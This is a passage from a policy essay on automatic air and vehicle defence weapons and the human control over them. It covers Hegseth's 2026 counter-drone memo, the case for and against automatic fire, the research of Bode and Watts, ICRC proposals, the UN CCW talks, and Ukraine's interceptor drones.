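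The memo targets delays in four areas: permission to connect equipment to military networks, access to radio frequencies, weapons safety reviews and legal reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials should finish the legal review of a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. When tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim approvals while the paperwork continues. They must also send a written explanation of any refusal to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work.

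The senior review of autonomous weapons is not among the four areas. According to the official announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo also leaves the rules for operational use unchanged and does not authorise violations of the law. It therefore gives base commanders no new permission to set a gun to engage targets automatically.

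The memo may still affect exempt weapons more than others. Without the senior review, safety and legal reviews are among the main checks left, and Hegseth wants them done faster. Faster reviews aren't necessarily worse, since repeating an identical review wastes time, but much depends on what counts as a material change. For example, a service might clear a gun for use with operator approval, and a base might then want to run it on automatic. The gun and its ammunition would be the same, but the risk to passing aircraft would be different, so a sensible official would insist on a fresh review. However, because refusals go on file and delays count as operational risks, that official would also have a reason to approve the change without one.

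Hegseth issued a corrected version dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the correction as mainly about who handles the legal work. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, and a line about coordinating a "fielding review" has been removed. Officials must record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

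The clause on robot vehicles may soon matter most. Hegseth has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts together. Its planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and are seeking powers for it to buy equipment, much as a service does (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). As a combatant command, it would have to keep its weapons within the exemptions or obtain specific approval. But the directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for design, testing and legal review. Unless the update adds the new command to that list, it could buy large numbers of self-defending drones without being explicitly responsible for testing them.

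## Why militaries accepted automatic fire, and how far the reasons reach

The American exemption put into writing what armed forces around the world had accepted much earlier. In 2017, SIPRI found air defence systems that it classed as automatic or semi-automatic in at least 89 countries, 63 of which had deployed more than one type. Only ten countries had developed or acquired vehicle defences.

These figures cover countries that owned the equipment, whether or not they let it fire without approval. SIPRI's category includes Patriot and Iron Dome, whose crews can insist on approving each shot. The oldest model still in use was a Soviet missile from 1957. The air defence figure is also old, although *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) still relied on it four years later. Active protection has spread since then. Six European countries outside SIPRI's ten have ordered or chosen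 such systems, which would bring the total to 16.

Automatic weapons aimed at people have found far fewer buyers. SIPRI counted 56 air defence systems and 17 vehicle systems but only three models of robotic sentry gun, a turret that detects and tracks people near a border or base. The South Korean company DODAAM originally designed one of them, the Super aEgis II, to fire on its own. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and then order the gun to fire. The company says all its customers use that mode. This account comes only from DODAAM, but a company selling an automatic gun has little reason to invent customers' doubts about it.

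Militaries have accepted automatic fire selectively. The usual case for it combines seven claims. Three are about the danger of waiting for approval: there is no time, there are too many targets, and a missed munition means certain loss. Three are about the risk of firing without it: the target is an object, it is easy to recognise, and the weapon covers a small area for a short time. The seventh is that a person can switch the weapon off.

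### What waiting for approval would cost

According to SIPRI, militaries intend automatic defences to fire without approval only when people could not respond in time. A tank under grenade fire is the clearest example. But officers in Iraq approved shots at mortar bombs, Iron Dome officers approve launches within seconds, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to respond.

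A lack of time for human approval also does not show that the computer will choose correctly. In a gunfight between a sentry gun and a soldier, there is no time for approval because whoever fires first may survive, but the buyers of the Super aEgis II still wanted a person to give the order to fire.

Bode and Watts call the number of targets a primary reason for automating air defence, because computers can track more targets at once, and faster, than operators can by hand. For example, SIPRI reports that Russia's S-400 missile system can track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at the same time.

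Approving 36 launches is more realistic. At three seconds each, one operator would need 108 seconds and four would need 27. Large numbers are therefore a strong reason to automate tracking and ranking, but a weaker reason to automate the decision to fire. They are a decisive reason to automate firing only when the attack is also fast or the defence is short of trained people.

The claim of certain loss is strongest for a weapon that SIPRI calls the "last line of defence". Nothing else will stop a missile that gets past a ship's close-in gun, and the same is largely true of a grenade that gets past a tank's active protection. Even then the loss is not quite certain, since armour may hold and missiles sometimes fail. The claim is much weaker for a base or a town, because most mortar bombs and rockets hit nobody and people can take shelter.

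The claim also assumes that the threat is real. If the track is a friendly jet, holding fire harms no one. The *Stark*'s defences did not fire and 37 sailors died, whereas the Tornado's crew died because a battery fired. The operators did not know which situation they were in, so they could not decide whether to fire from the size of the possible loss alone.

### What firing without approval would risk

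Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, observed in a 2020 publication that Bode and Watts quote that Phalanx and Iron Dome "target munitions rather than people". This is a strong moral reason for treating them differently from weapons that target people, because a rocket cannot surrender or be wounded and has nobody inside it.

However, this describes only what the weapon is meant to hit. Patriot was also defending against missiles when it killed three airmen in 2003. An aircraft is an object with people in it, and they are protected only if the computer can tell an aircraft from a missile. The hardware doesn't limit a gun to munitions either. Bode and Watts quote the Russian exporter of the AK-630M-2, a close-in naval gun, advertising it for use against soldiers and firing positions on the shore.

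How easily the target can be recognised therefore matters a great deal. The usual tests of speed and path work well for mortar bombs, because almost nothing else flies like them, but badly for missiles that fly like aircraft. Even rockets can have unexpected lookalikes, as in 2018, when Iron Dome mistook machine-gun fire for rockets.

Stricter criteria would reduce such errors, but Bode and Watts, drawing on work by the weapons policy specialist Richard Moyes, explain that a computer with a very precise description of its target will miss a real missile that flies a little slower or comes from a different angle. Designers who fear this will broaden the description, as they did with Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles. The two friendly aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in the 2003 war, a rate the US Army called "unacceptable".

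Enemies can make recognition harder too. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that hacking, false signals and other deception make automatic weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. A system that does well on a test range will therefore probably do no better in combat, and may do worse.

A small, controlled area limits the harm from any remaining errors. Stop Killer Robots wrote that Phalanx and Iron Dome operate "within tight parameters in relatively controlled environments". The ICRC finds that militaries use most autonomous weapons where there are no civilians, or where barriers keep them out.

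Militaries seem to take the surroundings into account. According to SIPRI, the ship version of Phalanx can also fire at small boats, while the land version engages only incoming projectiles. SIPRI thinks the main reason is that collateral damage and wrongful engagements are more likely on land.

Still, the description fits a weapon on a warship in the open ocean much better than it fits the others. C-RAM fires over Baghdad, Iron Dome over Israeli towns, and Trophy in the streets of Gaza. An infantryman standing in a danger zone is at risk even if the zone is small.

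The time limit is also less strict than it sounds. A burst of fire lasts seconds, but a crew may leave the weapon on for days. Bode and Watts note the concern that conditions can change between activation and firing. For example, a commander may activate a gun when the sky is empty, and a helicopter may arrive an hour later.

The off switch is the least convincing of the seven reasons for accepting automatic fire. SIPRI reports that a commander can stop an air defence system at any time, and the ICRC believes that people supervising close-in guns and vehicle defences can cancel an attack "when necessary". This is wrong for a tank under fire, because the crew can only stop the system from making a second mistake after it has made the first. A late abort sometimes works with slower weapons, as it did for the Israeli F-15 in 2021.

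### Which reasons work together

A little algebra shows how the claims depend on each other. Let p be the probability that a track is a real munition on course to hit. Let L be the harm that a correct shot prevents, less any harm its fragments cause, and H the harm from shooting at the wrong thing. Firing at every such track does more good than harm if

pL > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p > H / (H + L)

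If a wrong shot is five times as bad as letting a munition through, automatic fire makes sense only when at least 83% of the tracks are real. In Iraq, nine of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 82%, were against real missiles, which is just short of that threshold. Eleven engagements are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the factor of five is only an illustration. Someone who expected each ballistic missile to hit a barracks would choose a much lower factor.

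Time and numbers do not appear in this formula. They matter for a different question, whether asking a person would improve the result. Suppose an operator would stop a share r of the wrong shots, but would also lose a share w of the correct ones through delay or doubt. Approval is then worth having if

r(1 − p)H > wpL

For a grenade fired at close range, w is practically 1, because a crew that has to approve the shot will miss every interception. The condition then holds only if the weapon does more harm than good and should be off anyway. For the Patriot crew facing the Tornado, w was lower, but r was close to zero because the crew had almost no information to help them catch the error. For the battle captains in Iraq, w was low for most mortar bombs, and r was reasonably high because they could check the airspace for friendly aircraft.

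None of the seven claims is enough on its own to justify automatic fire. A shortage of time or a large number of targets is a reason not to wait for approval, but a weapon that usually picks the wrong target still should not fire. The claim that the target is an object adds little unless the computer can recognise that object, and the off switch only limits how often a mistake is repeated.

Easy recognition comes closest to justifying automatic fire on its own. If p were almost exactly 1, an operator would have hardly any wrong shots to stop, and automatic fire would be sensible even with minutes to spare. But recognising the target gives no information about what is behind it. The *Jarrett*'s stray rounds hit a friendly battleship, and a burst at a correctly identified mortar bomb can hit a passing helicopter. Automatic fire is therefore tolerable only when the target is recognisable and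 the surroundings are controlled. A shortage of time, or a fast attack by many munitions, can then make it necessary.

A tank attacked with grenades when no infantry are nearby meets all these conditions. When Patriot operated among friendly aircraft, decisions were urgent and the stakes were high, but recognition was unreliable and the surroundings were not controlled.

### Did air defence lower the standard?

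Bode and Watts think that the acceptance itself did damage. In their view, over decades of practice and without public debate, militaries came to regard a weapon as under human control even when a person does very little.

They began with a catalogue of 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. It includes 11 close-in systems, 11 that defend wider areas and six that intercept ballistic missiles. For each system, they recorded what the computer does and how upgrades changed this. Where they could, they recorded how quickly the system responds and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough measures of how much a person can still do.

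They then studied four systems involved in shootdowns. An Aegis cruiser destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Patriot batteries hit the two friendly jets in 2003, a Buk missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and an Iranian Tor-M1 shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020.

Bode and Watts found that operators had gone from controlling weapons to watching computers. Operators usually have little to do, yet they must know when the computer is wrong, a role Bode and Watts call "minimal but impossibly complex". To do it well, an operator needs to understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, know what is happening nearby, and be able to question the computer instead of over-trusting it. They found that these conditions were often missing. Militaries responded to accidents by adjusting tactics, without asking whether so much automation was a good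 idea. As a result, they argue, the operator's reduced role became an unspoken norm.

In a written answer in 2014, a British minister said that in British operations a person assesses every target and authorises every release of weapons. He said that people also acquire the targets, except with a small number of defensive systems such as Phalanx, and that even with these a human had to "authorise weapons release". When a Phalanx is on automatic, that can only mean that someone authorised it to fire at whatever later meets its criteria, yet the minister used the same word that one would use for approving a single shot.

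The evidence for the wider claim is weaker. Bode and Watts chose their four cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often supervision fails. None of the four is a close-in gun, although such guns make up 11 of the 28 systems, and the study leaves out vehicle defences. Automatic fire is most common and easiest to justify in these two kinds of weapon.

The Iran Air case also shows the opposite problem, too little trust, because the crew disbelieved correct information from their computer. Bode and Watts acknowledge this. They also write that Patriot's targeting algorithm was "trained on a data set", which suggests machine learning. But the British inquiry describes only criteria that were too broad, so the Patriot case is weak evidence of how software that learns from examples would behave.

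The norm, if there is one, has not spread everywhere. Sentry-gun buyers asked for an operator's approval before the gun fired, and the US Army's battle captains gave the order to fire even though their gun had an automatic mode. The best support for Bode and Watts came later, in a chapter of the Pentagon's April 2026 doctrine that discusses AI initiating actions in targeting generally. But the chapter is an explicit proposal, and unspoken habits may have had little to do with it.

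Others draw the opposite lesson from these weapons, that automation can be lawful and reasonably safe if people set narrow limits. The ICRC comes close to this position. It says the limits militaries already place on targets, locations and supervision show how such limits can help users comply with the law, although it does not think they solve every problem. Stop Killer Robots concluded in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control".

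Russia goes much further. At a UN meeting in September 2026, its delegate said that autonomous weapons had "big advantages" for protecting people under the laws of war, that there was no convincing case for new restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. An automatic transcript of the meeting appears under the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The history of point defence does not support so broad a conclusion. Point-defence weapons are as safe as they are because of their limits, so their record is very little evidence of how safe weapons without those limits would be.

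The two lessons conflict less than they seem to because they come from different weapons. Bode and Watts are most persuasive about missile systems that monitor wide areas full of aircraft. Their opponents' best examples are guns and vehicle defences that fire only at munitions a few hundred metres away.

### What the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch want

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. It counts close-in guns and active protection systems as autonomous weapons, so they would fall under the restrictions.

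Its legal reasoning starts with the law counting acts of violence as attacks "whether in offence or in defence", so shooting down a missile is an attack. In the ICRC's view, the attack begins when someone activates the weapon, because no human decision follows. That person must therefore judge in advance whether every shot the weapon might take would be lawful.

This is feasible only if the targets' legal status is unlikely to change in the meantime. A missile is what lawyers call a military objective "by nature". The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts this with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A weapon set to attack the bus while it carried soldiers might later hit civilian passengers. The ICRC therefore wants to limit autonomous weapons to attacking military objectives by nature.

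The ICRC's proposal would do more to preserve point defence than to protect people inside machines. Its examples of military objectives by nature include tanks and warships, which have crews. The proposed ban covers weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target description represents a person, so it probably would not cover a weapon that targets a warship's radar signature. The American directive's use of the word "materiel" leaves a similar gap.

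The ICRC also wants autonomous weapons used only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, a limit that would be hard to apply to the weapons it seems willing to accept. A ship's gun can often meet that condition, but Iron Dome exists to protect civilians in towns, and Trophy has mostly been used in built-up areas. A treaty would need to make an exception for intercepting munitions or require approval for each shot over a town. Israeli Iron Dome crews normally give that approval already, so the rule might change little for them except in the largest salvos. Requiring approval for Trophy would effectively ban it in cities.

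Human Rights Watch was suspicious of these systems from early on. Its 2012 report, *Losing Humanity*, quoted by Bode and Watts, discussed Phalanx and Iron Dome and found that people, where they had any role, could only accept or override the computer's plan, and had only seconds to do so. The report called for more research on these systems as forerunners of fully autonomous weapons. This warning about where the technology might lead was quite different from Stop Killer Robots' 2020 verdict. The coalition now wants to prohibit weapons that target people or escape meaningful human control and to restrict the others, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026). The ICRC draws nearly the same division.

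### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement.

The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the expert group's draft of December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. It adds that a system still counts if a person has set the target's parameters. Phalanx on automatic and Trophy would both meet this description, even though their usual targets have nobody inside. The word "can" might also cover a C-RAM gun whose captain approves every shot. Meeting the description would not make any of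 them illegal.

The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, said that 128 countries backed the text. Austria's delegate complained soon afterwards that a few delegations had made changes "at last minute", some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. In August the ICRC had already objected that the draft did not ban targeting people and no longer included a sentence limiting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. For rocket and missile defence, that sentence matters more than the rest of the text, because it would have turned the usual practice of firing at objects such as missiles into a rule.

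The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended before dawn on 21 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions require consensus among the treaty's 128 parties. InfoCom, a Greek news site, reported that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia raised procedural objections.

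The compromise gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)). Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and a Human Rights Watch official complained that it does not set out the steps needed to adopt new rules. The ICRC saw a missed opportunity, and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

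The three opponents are also leading makers of automatic defences. SIPRI credits the United States and Russia with the widest variety of air defence systems, and Israel and Russia with the widest variety of vehicle systems. The main proposals would leave defences such as Phalanx, Arena and Trophy in service under restrictions, so the three governments probably had more to lose from limits on weapons that attack. The conference's president said that the next two years would clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate. Defences against rockets and missiles will most likely fall into the second group.

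### Slow drones

The usual reasons for automatic fire are harder to apply to drones. Under the assumptions of the earlier time budget, an operator facing a slow attack drone has about 78 seconds, enough to check that it is hostile.

Seventy-eight seconds is not enough for one operator to check many drones properly. If a proper check takes 20 seconds (an assumption), the operator can finish three, and the fourth check would end two seconds too late. The operator could approve 26 drones at three seconds each, but would have no time to look at any of them properly. Checking all 26 carefully would take nine operators, so an army can solve the problem if it has enough trained people.

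Ukraine has faced this problem on a large scale. Since 2025 it has used small interceptor drones against the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that flies at roughly 50 metres per second. One of the best known is the Sting, made by the Ukrainian group Wild Hornets. In its usual form, a pilot uses the interceptor's camera to steer it into the target. The pilot chooses the target and, before the collision, sees it far more closely than a Patriot operator ever does.

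This control takes up a lot of a pilot's time. Suppose a group of Shaheds appears 10 kilometres away, the pilot needs 20 seconds to choose a target and launch, and the interceptor flies straight at it at 80 metres per second. The first interception comes after about 89 seconds, the second after 144 and the third after 178. By then the remaining drones are about a kilometre away, too close for another attempt. So one pilot can stop at most three, and stopping a group of 20 would take seven pilots who never missed.

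If software flew the interceptor once the pilot had picked a target, the pilot could move straight on to the next drone. Assuming a launch is still useful when the drone is 1.5 kilometres away, one operator could assign eight interceptors, and three operators could deal with all 20 drones. This would still be a semi-autonomous weapon under the American definitions, because a person selects each target. The number of drones is therefore a good reason to automate the interceptor's flight, but it is a reason to automate target selection only when there are too few people to select every target.

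Faster decisions would not solve every problem, either. Bode and Watts cite media reports that Russia's Pantsir-S1, a gun and missile system with automated functions, struggled to stop small, slow drones in Libya, and that drone attacks destroyed some of the vehicles. Having a machine rather than a person approve the shot does not help if the radar fails to pick up the drone in time.

Recognition also gets harder. A Shahed flies at about the speed of a light propeller aircraft, and the defenders' own interceptors and reconnaissance drones may be in the same sky. Iron Dome has already shot down Israeli Skylark drones. Speed and trajectory are not enough to tell these aircraft apart, so the computer would need to interpret images. SIPRI warned in 2017 that automatic target recognition deteriorates rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. The technology has improved since then, but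 attackers can still choose to strike on a foggy night, when recognition is harder.

The ICRC would have a further objection if the interceptors also coordinated as a swarm. It argues that complex swarms can behave in ways nobody planned, and that a commander could hardly anticipate the effects of one that relied on machine learning. It thinks such a weapon would probably be unlawful by nature, even if its makers intended it only for defence.

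How much harm a mistake does depends heavily on where the defence operates. Civil flights over Ukraine stopped in February 2022, so an automatic interceptor there would be more likely to destroy a friendly drone than an airliner. Near an American base beside a busy airport, the same error rate could be unacceptable. Ukraine needed pilots to steer its interceptors, so its use of them doesn't prove that it rejects automatic fire on principle. Still, LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, lists Ukraine among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol in November, even though few countries have more reason to want a fast defence against drones.
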